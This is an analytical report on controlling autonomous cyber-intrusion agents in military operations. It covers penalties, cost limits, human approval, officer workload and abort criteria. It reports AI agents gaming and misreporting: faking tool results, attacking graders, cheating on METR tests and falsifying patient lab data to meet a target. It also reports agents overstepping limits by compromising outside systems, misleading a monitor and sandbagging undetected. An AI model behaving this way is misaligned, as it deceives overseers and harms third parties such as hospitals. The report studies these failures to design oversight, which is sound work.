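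METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For about 60% of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels in detail and thinks the two motives often overlap.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. A developer can lock the answers away if agents want those, but if they want to defeat the grader, an extra check may give them something else to attack. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 run records that METR examined contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of the method. An agent that can falsify its own record lowers the detection rate, and in the example above, a fall from one half to one tenth raises the necessary penalty from 120 to 600. An intrusion agent would have a similar opportunity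 if headquarters judged its success from the agent's own reports.

Some agents, however, ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help others, so they weren't simply maximising their own scores. OpenAI traces the improvised messaging to training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. Habits from training can evidently carry over to situations where they earn the agent nothing. The penalty calculation therefore shows which behaviour training favours, but it can't predict what an agent will do on a given occasion. The evidence on how the behaviour arose in training comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover it.

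### Test scores that count cheating

Cheating can also mislead a commander who chooses an agent by its test scores. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the break-in, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. It tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is how many hours a task would take a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

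| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Grading only the results would produce the last figure, and an armed force relying on it could believe it had bought an agent that could do weeks of work within the rules.

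### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Agents also break rules under pressure in ordinary office work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks with a performance target and rules to respect. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the patients in the database qualified. Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they qualified too. An agent that must show a server capacity of 540 to 660 messages an hour could similarly tamper with the measurement instead of the server.

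Agents broke constraints in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Presenting the target as desirable instead of required didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 broke constraints in 25% of runs when the target was presented as desirable and 17.5% when it was presented as required, a difference of only three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, though Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate could be as high as 8.8%. The same model attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's cyber tests, so a clean record in office tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave during an intrusion.

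In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pushing agents to persist. They gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, with nobody available to ask. In half of the runs with a rule, they told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without the push to persist | Violations with it |
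|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In the runs with the push to persist, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on screen, and in a sample of these the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. Half of the extra violations happened before anyone sent the agent back to work, so the opening instructions were enough to cause that half.

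ROE usually reach a unit as a separate document from higher headquarters, so military staff should copy every limit into the tasking itself. They should also leave out stock phrases such as "do not stop until the mission is complete". The effect of this pressure to persist varies greatly between models. Under it, GLM 5.3 violated rules set out in a document in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Neither study varied the rewards used in training, so they show how agents respond to pressure but not where the tendency comes from.

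### Limits on average and on rare harm

Constrained optimisation replaces the penalty with a limit. Engineers define a cost that is separate from the reward and train the agent to:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many missions, and d is the highest average cost the engineers will accept. In the detour example, if each breach has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, the agent may take the detour in one mission out of ten. Raising the reward for success from 100 points to 1,000 doesn't change that limit, which is the main advantage over a fixed penalty.

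The training software commonly enforces the limit with a penalty, which it raises when the average rate of breaches is above the limit and lowers when the rate is below it. In this example the penalty would settle at 60, where the two routes are worth the same. But if the grader misses half the breaches, the agent can take the detour in one mission out of five and still appear to be within the limit.

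A limit on the average also permits rare, severe harm. Suppose the cost is the length of a hospital outage and the limit is an average of six minutes per mission. All three of these invented agents meet it:

| Agent | Outages | Average per mission | Chance of an outage over one hour | Average over the worst 1% of missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes in every mission | 6 minutes | None | 6 minutes |
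| B | 100 hours in 1 mission out of 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours |
| C | 1,000 hours in 1 mission out of 10,000 | 6 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 10 hours |

Engineers can instead limit the probability of serious harm, for example by allowing an outage of more than an hour in at most 1 mission out of 10,000. This rules out agent B but allows agent C, which could leave the hospital without its systems for six weeks, because a probability limit doesn't restrict how far harm exceeds the threshold. Limiting the average outage over the worst 1% of missions to one hour would rule out both agents.

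The commander who wrote "its services must not suffer" would reject all three agents. Engineers can set the limit at zero, but testing can't show that an agent will always stay within it. They would need about 30,000 test missions without a serious outage just to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 missions, and that result would apply only to networks similar to the simulated ones.

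### A defensive agent that displays the red cross

Penalties and cost limits cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought to measure. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), describe one that engineers could easily overlook. In their example, a defensive agent learns by trial and error to minimise the number of successful attacks on a military network. Many such agents can set up decoys that make a system look like something else. The agent might find in past data that attackers tend to avoid Red Cross systems, or read online that the Red Cross emblem gives protection. It could then improve its score by marking its own network as a Red Cross system.

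An agent's misuse of a protected emblem would break the law of armed conflict even if no operator had intended or foreseen it. Kwik and Wiese argue that the ban is absolute, so the violation doesn't depend on intent or on whether the emblem deceived anyone. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the agent only defends, which makes it harder to write a simple rule against disguises.

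The argument is hypothetical, with no cited case of an agent doing this. But each step is plausible, and the harm would spread beyond the network involved. If the enemy brigade's defensive agent put a red cross on its logistics server, the intrusion agent should stop. After encountering a few false emblems, attackers might stop trusting the real ones, including the hospital's.

Kwik and Wiese propose extra training with human examples to limit which signs, domains and addresses an agent may imitate. They also recommend the ICRC's digital emblem, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge. The extra training would prevent this trick, which is already known, but not tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

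### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is an attempt to deal with situations that engineers didn't foresee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and tried it in small simulated worlds, including one where a robot meets lava that its designer had never considered. The agent treats its stated reward as evidence of what the author wanted in the situations the author had in mind. It estimates the author's true aim with Bayes' rule:

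P(aim | stated reward, foreseen situations) ∝ P(stated reward | aim, foreseen situations) × P(aim)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely an aim seemed beforehand. The term before it is the probability that an author with that aim would have written this reward, given the situations they were considering.

Suppose engineers reward an agent for halving a server's capacity, and in every training network the server has a physical machine to itself. The engineers might want only the reduction, or they might also want to avoid harming other customers. Both aims lead to the same behaviour in the training networks, so the reward is equally good evidence for both. When the agent finds the brigade and the hospital sharing one machine, it can't tell which aim the engineers had. A cautious agent chooses an action that is acceptable under both, such as a smaller reduction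 that leaves the hospital unaffected, or no action at all.

Engineers using this on a military operation would need a record of the situations they had considered, and the agent would have to recognise when it was in a different one. The true aim must also be among those the agent considers. If nobody includes "never display a protected emblem", the agent can't give that aim any weight. The agent also needs a safe fallback, because stopping halfway through a change can do damage, as it can when side-effect penalties are used.

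The hardest part is probably deciding which differences matter. Every enemy network differs from the training networks in some way, so an agent that became cautious at every difference would never act. Because a language model doesn't use its reward while it works, engineers would also have to add this reasoning to its planning or train it to behave as if it reasoned this way. Results from a small simulated world are little evidence that they could do so for an intrusion agent.

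### Whether better training is enough

One could reasonably reply that these are faults in particular training runs and that developers are correcting them. OpenAI says it improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment through changes to its training, from the mix of initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra committed fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI's simulated attacks on outsiders suggest the opposite. Some models also had low violation rates in office tests, which shows that a model can be persistent and still obey rules.

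Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that the rate of violations had fallen in five product families and risen in four. A lower rate may also mean that a model hides its violations better. For this reason, METR warned in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. Tests of Astra give some support to this concern. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, though this does not show that it would do so without being told.

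Besides training, changing the agent's software and instructions can help. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the agent software and instructions from its commercial coding product. The models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is encouraging for a commander, who can change the instructions on the day of the operation but not the training. It also means that good behaviour in a commercial product may depend on instructions that a military version would lack.

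An armed force that trains its own agent could include tasks where the right answer is to stop and report, and give that answer full marks. It should pair each of these with a task where the action forbidden in the first is allowed, as Lee and colleagues do in their benchmark to detect excessive caution. Otherwise the agent could earn full marks by always stopping. The force should also repeat its scope tests after every round of training, because a few weeks of exercises scored only on captured flags could weaken the restraint the developer trained into the model.

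## Which targeting judgments can be settled in advance, and which need a human during the operation?

Someone has to decide which judgments an agent may make alone, however well it is trained. Staff can pre-encode a judgment by writing it into the tasking before launch, or require runtime approval, which means the agent must ask a person before it acts. Pre-encoded judgments are fast and work without a connection, while runtime approval lets a person use facts that weren't available at launch. If neither is possible, staff can forbid the action.

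### Tests for sorting judgments

Six questions help to separate the judgments in a commander's order that can be settled in advance from those that need a human during the operation. Can the staff know the relevant facts before launch? Will those facts stay true until the operation ends? Can the agent recognise them in the network? Do the people responsible agree on the standard to apply? Can someone undo a mistake? Is there time to ask a human?

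Staff can give the agent a permission in advance if they know the facts, expect them to last, agree on the standard and have given the agent a way to recognise when the permission applies. If any of these conditions is missing, a person should decide during the operation. If there is no time to ask, staff should forbid the action. They can accept more doubt about an action whose effects can be undone, such as a brief slowdown, than about a deletion.

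The table applies these questions to ten judgments that could arise under the logistics order. It assumes the agent can reach headquarters, since the order requires it to report.

| Judgment | Known before launch? | Stays true? | Agent can recognise it? | Standard agreed? | Mistake can be undone? | Time to ask? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade's server is the target | Yes | Probably until morning | Yes, by its address and a second feature | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Staff, in advance |
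| The hospital's systems are off limits | Partly | Partly | Only some of them | Yes | Often not | Yes | Staff forbid it in advance |
| The route passes through an unlisted machine | No | No | The owner may be unclear | Partly | Usually | Yes | Duty officer |
| The target machine also serves the hospital | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | Partly | Yes, before 02:00 | Commander, with legal advice |
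| New facts raise the expected civilian harm | No | No | Sometimes | No | Often not | Usually | Commander, with legal advice |
| Heavy traffic would justify a 70% loss | Yes, as a condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Staff, in advance |
| A temporary effect would become permanent | Yes, it violates the end state | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Staff forbid it in advance |
| The operation would enter a third country | Sometimes | No | Often not | No | No | Yes | Staff forbid it, and only higher authority can allow it |
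| The force has crossed early | No | Yes | Only if headquarters sends word | Yes, if the order covers it | Mostly | Yes | Staff set the response, and the commander gives the signal |
| The hospital's services slow down | No | No | Only if it can observe them | Yes | Partly | No | Staff set the response in advance |

Even a named target needs an expiry time, because the brigade may stop using the server after the staff have verified it. The staff could tell the agent to recheck the address and the second feature at 01:45, and not to begin if either has changed.

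Many targeting judgments involve both setting a rule and deciding whether it applies to a particular machine. The staff can decide days ahead that the hospital is off limits, but they can't classify a storage system nobody knows about yet, so the duty officer has to decide about unlisted machines during the operation.

Proportionality fails more of the tests than almost any other judgment, because the law gives no figure for "excessive" harm and the facts may change overnight. The staff can avoid part of the problem by replacing the broad question with a narrower one, such as whether delays to hospital messages stay within the ten-minute limit. The agent can check this without weighing harm to patients against military advantage, but it will sometimes stop when a commander could lawfully have continued.

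People and software can share a judgment, as in the case of the early crossing. The agent can't see the river, but a commander can signal that the last unit is across, and the tasking can require the agent to restore the server when it receives the signal. The agent needs approval to do more than the order permits, but not to do less. In the hospital case, waiting for an answer could make the harm worse, so the agent should reduce the effect first and report afterwards.

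### Who may approve a cyber effect in the United States

The published US rules cover who may approve a cyber operation in more detail than when an agent must ask for approval. Until President Trump withdrew it in 2018, Presidential Policy Directive 20 required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. Slowing the brigade's server might not have met that threshold, but disabling a hospital's systems probably would have. That judgment depended on a forecast made before launch, which an agent could invalidate by changing its route during the operation.

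The directive's thresholds, such as loss of life or serious retaliation, are still a useful list of consequences that an agent shouldn't risk without asking a human.

The memorandum NSPM-13 reportedly moved some approvals to lower levels. SC Media's *Lawmaker urges review of cyber engagement rules* lists it among the reforms since 2018 that gave US Cyber Command more autonomy. Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber operations, still complained in 2025 that the rules were too restrictive. Delegating approvals this way could shorten an agent's wait for an answer, because the person who can approve an action is closer to the operation, but it doesn't give the agent authority to approve actions itself.

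The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, supports that reading. It defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority is exercised, which excludes software. The memorandum replaces an earlier one on AI but doesn't mention NSPM-13. It also calls for a classified annex, so the government could have changed its cyber approval rules without the public knowing.

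The best-known US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Directive 3000.09, doesn't apply to intrusion agents. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites its requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded autonomous cyber systems, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition kept the exclusion. The lack of a physical weapon can't be the whole reason for the exclusion, because the directive covers "non-kinetic" force by other autonomous weapon systems.

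NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. By early October, news outlets did not appear to have reported an updated version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one and, if so, whether it still excludes cyber capabilities.

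Even if they are, NSPM-11 covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agent that stays silent inside an air-gapped network, as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents might, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Another new rule does cover cyber weapons, including those that use AI to decide how to attack. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), in force since 15 July, requires staff to test such tools before use. The tests cover collateral damage, command and control, misuse and how easily someone else could take over the tool. In an emergency, a senior regional or functional commander may waive some, but not all, of these tests. The instruction counts harm to civilian data as collateral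 damage, which gives US testers a standard where the law is unsettled.

The instruction doesn't specify when a tool must get human approval once an operation has begun. That decision seems to be left to whoever writes the ROE and the tasking.

### What "human in the loop" means

Officials often respond to worries about autonomy by saying a human is in the loop, but people use the phrase differently. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which follows Directive 3000.09, a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, an operator can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

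By this definition, the agent in the logistics order could work all night without consulting anyone and still have a human in the loop, because the commander chose the server. But if the agent followed the brigade's traffic to a standby server on its own initiative, it would have selected a target.

Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* uses "in the loop" more strictly, to mean that a person approves or vetoes every significant action. The difference matters for a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but didn't publish. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

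A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, because the official was describing the present. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. One officer might consider following traffic to a standby server a technical detail, while another might consider it a new attack.

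### Encoding intent early

In their *Breaking Defense* article, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University call the usual answer, human approval of each lethal strike, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a machine asks for approval, it has already made choices that limit what the person can decide. Suppose the agent spends the evening preparing a route through a computer that the hospital also uses, then asks at 01:55 for permission to slow the brigade's server. The officer can approve a risky plan or cancel the operation, but has no time to ask for a better route.

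Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the agent's speed. Annett and Giordano therefore want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software from the start. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum. Slow-changing parts, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, are at one end, and quick reactions to local conditions are at the other. Engineers then apply a weighting function, which in its simplest form would be:

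S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Here f is how quickly a kind of behaviour changes, A(f) is the agent's own tendency towards that behaviour, W(f) is the weight the command gives it, and S(f) is how strongly it appears in practice. If the agent has a tendency of 0.5 to follow the brigade's traffic to a new machine, a weight of 0.2 would reduce that to 0.1.

The example also shows a problem with weights. A commander who hasn't cleared the standby server as a target wants the tendency to be zero, and a weight of zero is a prohibition. Weights suit matters of degree, such as how quickly to react to a change in traffic. The article presents no experiment and doesn't explain how to measure an agent's tendencies.

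The argument about timing is nevertheless convincing. Staff should give the agent its limits on routes and methods before it starts planning, and ask for approval while there are still alternatives. In the logistics order, that could mean reviewing the agent's plan at 22:00 instead of its final request at 01:55. But this works only for judgments that people can settle in advance. The agent could not learn from any weighting, for example, that the provider moved the hospital's records at midnight.

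### Enforcing authority while the agent works

Oktenli's proposal starts from the problem of delay. In his view, if an agent acts by default while an officer watches, any action it completes before the officer can respond is taken without authority. The commander is responsible for the consequence without having made the decision.

He would require the system to pause before any high-stakes action and proceed only if it received authorisation within a set time. Its freedom to act alone would depend on what the action affected. It might collect more data on its own, but it would need explicit approval for an action that risked irreversible harm. It would also have to hand control back to a person if its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action didn't match its own assessment. For each proposal, the system would act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

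For the logistics order, the software outside the model could let the agent read the server's settings but block its first change until the duty officer confirmed it. But because the software checks actions and not their consequences, it may not pause the agent when a permitted action becomes harmful.

Oktenli wrote mainly with battlefield systems in mind, where a strike happens at one moment, but a degradation lasts for hours, so approval given at 02:00 may no longer be justified at 05:00. The commander could make the approval expire every hour unless an officer renews it. This would take little time because it would add only five renewals after the initial approval.

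### Keeping humans deciding on each effect

Annett and Giordano's earlier paper, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), puts more emphasis on decisions during the operation than their *Breaking Defense* article does. They would give more latitude to functions that gather and classify information, but require "immediate human evaluation and approval" for choosing and engaging targets. They argue that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and collateral risk.

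Both texts use a model called "synthesized command" and leave responsibility with people, but the later one moves much of the human influence from individual decisions to the design of the software. An armed force would have to choose between them when new facts raised the expected harm to a hospital. The 2025 version would require the agent to wait for a person, whereas under the later version it might act on the weights it already had.

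The paper's evidence doesn't fully support the claim that only people can assess proportionality. A language model can list the relevant considerations and may include some that a tired officer misses. There is still a good reason to reserve the decision for a person, because the law sets no figure to test the agent against. A commander therefore can't measure how often the agent misjudges proportionality the way they could measure how often it misidentifies a server.

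Annett and Giordano accept that human decisions take longer and argue that the delay can improve discernment. Their argument is more persuasive for the logistics order than for defence against an incoming attack, because the attacker chooses when to begin. Approving each effect of the logistics order would also require few decisions: the start at 02:00, any increase in the loss, any new target and perhaps the hourly renewals. An agent that can't contact headquarters couldn't get these approvals, so it should receive only judgments that pass the tests for pre-encoding.

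### Whether the law always needs a human in the loop

By contrast, Dotterrer and colleagues at West Point cite earlier research and write that a person in the loop is "not always necessary" for AI to follow the spirit of the law of armed conflict. They add that agents may reduce errors people make under stress.

The claim is modest, since "not always" allows for many cases that do need a person, and following the spirit of the law is less than full compliance. It also seems right for some rows of the table. An agent can respect a ban on a listed hospital server without a person approving each step, and it won't forget the ban from fatigue.

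The claim rests on a 2025 study led by Allyson Hauptman, who is also one of the West Point authors. Dotterrer and colleagues cite the same study as finding that people trust an AI system more when its programmers have given it the team's ethical code. That trust is not evidence of compliance, because people can accept an agent's conduct without knowing what it did to a network. The argument about stress also needs a comparison between agents and people on the same task. Removing human stress doesn't remove the risk of a serious error, since the agents that attacked outsiders in the 2026 cyber tests were not tired or frightened.

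### How many requests one officer can handle

If an officer takes two minutes to review a request, they can handle 30 an hour. An agent that takes 1,000 steps an hour can then refer only 3% of them to that officer. Reviewing every step would take 34 officers working without a break. If one officer covers ten such agents, the agents can refer only 0.3% of their steps.

Even 3% is too high in practice, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they come at random moments, the average wait before a review begins is:

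Average wait = (review time ÷ 2) × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of the officer's time spent on reviews. At 24 requests an hour, the load is 0.8, so the average wait is 1 minute × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of 1,000 steps | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 1 minute |
| 24 | 2.4% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 2.7% | 9 minutes |
| 29 | 2.9% | 29 minutes |
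| 30 | 3.0% | Keeps growing |

An officer who is busy nearly all the time can't answer urgent requests quickly. Waits may be even longer because requests can arrive in bursts, as when one change in the network raises several questions at once. A commander who needs answers within five minutes should plan to refer at most about 2% of the agent's steps to the officer.

Dotterrer and colleagues describe the same trade-off without numbers. Checking every action removes the benefit of autonomy, while checking too rarely lets errors build up. They say researchers don't yet know when an agent most needs human direction or how it should signal that need.

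One option is for people to approve each task instead of each step. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* quotes Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, as saying "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". Commanders decide which tasks to delegate, and staff review an agent's output before directing it to the next task. Oktenli reports that humans intervened at only a handful of points in the GTG-1002 campaign, which targeted roughly 30 organisations. This shows that an intrusion can work with little human input, but those attackers had no reason to avoid harming a hospital that shared a provider with their target.

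When humans approve only a few steps, it matters more who decides when to ask them. Suppose 10 steps in every 1,000 need a human decision and the agent recognises nine of them. It would miss one an hour, or six during the logistics operation. An agent can flag decisions that it has low confidence in, as Dotterrer and colleagues suggest, but it won't flag those it gets confidently wrong. The staff should therefore let software outside the model trigger a request whenever the agent tries to contact a new machine, use a new type of action or exceed a set loss. The agent can add its own requests but shouldn't be able to remove any.

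### Automation bias and poor explanations

A person who receives a request may not really review it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper checks, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine seems to recognise this danger. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, says the doctrine warns the military against relying too much on AI results without human control.

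An officer who approves requests without reviewing them may still have a good record. If 99 of every 100 requests deserve approval, an officer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but the one wrong approval could be the request to act on the hospital's server. Headquarters can check for this by planting requests that a careful officer would refuse, provided the software can never carry them out. It can also record how long each decision takes. An officer who approves 60 requests in ten minutes has spent an average of ten seconds on each, which is barely enough time to read it.

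Trust can also fall too far. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research showing that people forgive mistakes by other people much more readily than mistakes by machines. After one bad request, a duty officer might start refusing good ones, and the agent would not get the human decisions it needs.

Better explanations could help, but making them longer often won't. Studies reviewed by Dotterrer and colleagues found that too much explanation can overload people in high-risk work. Explanations increased trust only when people considered them relevant to their own decisions, and they worked best when the system also gave its confidence. In cybersecurity, staff are likely to miss or ignore explanations that don't arrive through the channels they already use. An officer who works by radio and a shared log probably won't open a separate window to read a long explanation.

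More trust isn't always desirable, though, because a clear and confident explanation of a bad request could make automation bias worse. The explanation also comes from the model that requests approval, and Anthropic's tests showed that a model's repeated claims about a simulation could mislead a monitor. The software should therefore take facts such as the address, the time and the measured traffic from its own records, and keep them separate from the agent's interpretation.

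### What a request must contain

A useful request names one action on one system for a set period. It explains why the existing order doesn't cover the action, lists the evidence and the important unknowns, and predicts the effect on anyone the order protects. It also covers whether the effect can be undone, what else the agent could do, and when the officer must answer. For the standby server, it could read:

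*Requested action: reduce the capacity of the standby server at the address below by 45% to 55%, from 03:00 to 08:00. Reason for asking: the order covers only the old server. Measured: since 02:31, nine out of ten of the brigade's messages have gone through the standby server. Not known: whether the hospital uses the same physical machine. Possible harm: the hospital's systems could slow down. Reversal: about five minutes, if access continues. Alternative: leave the standby server alone and accept faster brigade messages. Earlier approvals tonight: start of the effect at 02:00. Decision needed by: 02:50. If there is no answer: no action on the standby server.*

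The officer can read this in less than a minute, and the unknown is as prominent as the reason to act. If the request left out the unknown, the officer might assume somebody had checked the hospital. Listing earlier approvals also helps the officer notice when small extensions add up to an operation nobody would have approved as a whole.

Two minutes may be enough to reject this request but not to approve it, because someone would have to verify a new target, find out who else uses the machine and get legal advice. The duty officer may also lack the authority to add a target. The request should therefore go straight to the commander, with an intelligence officer and the legal adviser already on call. If they can't answer the question about the hospital by 02:50, a signature from the duty officer would put a human in the loop only as a formality.

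## When should an agent abort, and what should it do then?

If an agent asks about acting on a new system and gets no answer, it can leave that system alone. A missing answer is harder to handle once an effect has begun, because the agent may learn something at 04:00 that would have stopped the commander from ordering the operation at 02:00.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive (full text in Quéguiner (2006), *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*). The neighbouring duties to verify a target and choose careful methods fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel doesn't specify who must act,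 so it plausibly applies to anyone who can stop the attack, including a duty officer.

An AI agent has no legal duties of its own. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that to a machine. This makes "becomes apparent" hard to apply when only the agent is watching. Suppose the agent finds patient records on the brigade's machine at 04:00 and doesn't report them. On a narrow reading, nobody would have to stop the attack because nothing has become apparent to any person, which would favour a commander who had ordered the agent to stay silent.

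Quéguiner gives some grounds for rejecting it, arguing that attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and must update that information if time passes between the planning and the attack. He is discussing verification before an attack, but it would be odd if the duty to look ended when the attack began. The safest policy is for the staff to treat any information that reaches the agent as having reached the commander.

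An agent can also have the evidence and misread it, as Mythos 5 did when it kept writing that real systems were simulated. The staff should therefore base abort criteria on things that software can detect, such as a file labelled as a patient record, rather than on conclusions that the agent might wrongly reject, such as "the target is civilian".

The ICRC also wants commanders to assess in advance every strike that an autonomous weapon could make while it is active, including the effect of foreseeable changes, which it accepts is possible only under strict constraints. Its definition concerns weapons that respond to sensors measuring things like heat or movement, so it may not cover an intrusion agent, but the same reasoning applies. If the staff can't list the changes that should stop the agent, they have probably given it too much freedom.

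If the effect of the logistics order counts as an attack, suspending the attack requires the agent to restore the server's capacity, because the effect continues after the agent stops working.

### Abort criteria

The logistics order needs at least seven abort criteria. The agent should stop pursuing the mission if it can't confirm the target, is about to cross a limit, or discovers that a protected service depends on the server. It should also stop if it runs out of time or has made all the changes it is allowed, can't reach its operators, sees signs of deception, or has no permitted route left.

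"About to cross" needs a number, because restoring the server takes time. Suppose the brigade starts sending 1,000 messages an hour while the server can pass only 600. With every minute that goes by, messages arrive another 24 seconds late, so the ten-minute limit on hospital messages is reached after 25 minutes. The agent has to act earlier:

Trigger = limit − (growth per minute × minutes needed to restore)

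If restoration takes five minutes, the delay grows by two minutes in that time, so the agent must begin restoring when messages are eight minutes late. If restoration takes fifteen minutes, the agent must begin when messages are four minutes late.

Deception makes the decision to abort harder because real and planted warnings can look the same. Quéguiner notes that Yugoslavia used decoys against NATO's bombing in 1999, and that such tricks are lawful unless they lead the attacker to mistake civilians for a military target and strike them. In the Second World War, false British reports led German aircraft to bomb populated parts of English cities. The enemy brigade might plant a hospital's name on its own server to make the agent leave. The agent should leave anyway, because ignoring a genuine warning would be worse than losing the effect.

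Cautious criteria also cause false alarms. If each of the seven has an independent 5% chance of stopping a sound mission, about 30% of sound missions will end early. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm that results when the agent fails to finish its mission. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) describes an agent that protects the computers on military vehicles and weapons. Kott accepts that the agent may break a friendly computer, because enemy malware could cause death or destruction if the agent does nothing. If an agent aborts the logistics order, the commander loses the chance to delay some of the enemy's messages, which is a much smaller loss unless the withdrawal depends on that delay.

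### No permitted route left

The last criterion matters most because a capable agent is least likely to recognise it. The agent can easily check whether an address matches, but it is harder to tell when to give up, because it can nearly always think of something else to try. If training has rewarded it only for success, it treats a blocked route as another problem to solve, and the remaining solutions increasingly lie outside its limits. Something like this happened with OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym and with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that couldn't abort its exercise.

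The agent therefore has to be able to report failure as a mission result. The tasking can define that result ("no effect, limits respected"), specify a report format and provide a way to end the mission. Training also has to reward such reports.

The staff also shouldn't let the model decide when its options have run out. They could set a latest start time of 04:00, since an effect that begins after most of the force has crossed achieves little. The software outside the model could also end the mission after, say, five refused actions. Both rules will sometimes stop an agent that was one permitted step from success. But repeated refusals are good evidence that the agent is looking for gaps in its permissions, which is the behaviour the staff most need to interrupt.

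The commander also needs a plan for the withdrawal to go ahead without the server slowdown, in case the agent aborts. Otherwise, the duty officer will be under pressure at 03:50 to approve a route through the hospital's systems.

### What the agent does after it aborts

An order to abort ends the agent's mission but doesn't specify what it should do next. Suppose at 04:00 the server is at half capacity and the agent discovers that the slowdown is delaying the hospital's messages. The table compares six possible defaults, assuming the effect doesn't expire on its own.

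| Default | What happens to the hospital's messages | Who can still end the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: take no further action | They stay late | The brigade or the hosting provider |
| Hold: keep the effect as it is and keep watching | They stay late | The agent |
| Hand back: ask a person to decide | They stay late until someone answers | The duty officer, through the agent |
| Restore: undo the agent's own changes | They recover as the queue clears | The agent has ended it |
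| Withdraw: remove the agent's files and access, then leave | They stay late | The brigade or the hosting provider |
| Self-delete: erase the agent and its records | They stay late | The brigade or the hosting provider |

Only restoring helps the hospital, so for this order the agent should restore first, then report and withdraw. Before 02:00 there is nothing to restore, and stopping does no harm. The right default abort action therefore depends on what the agent has already changed.

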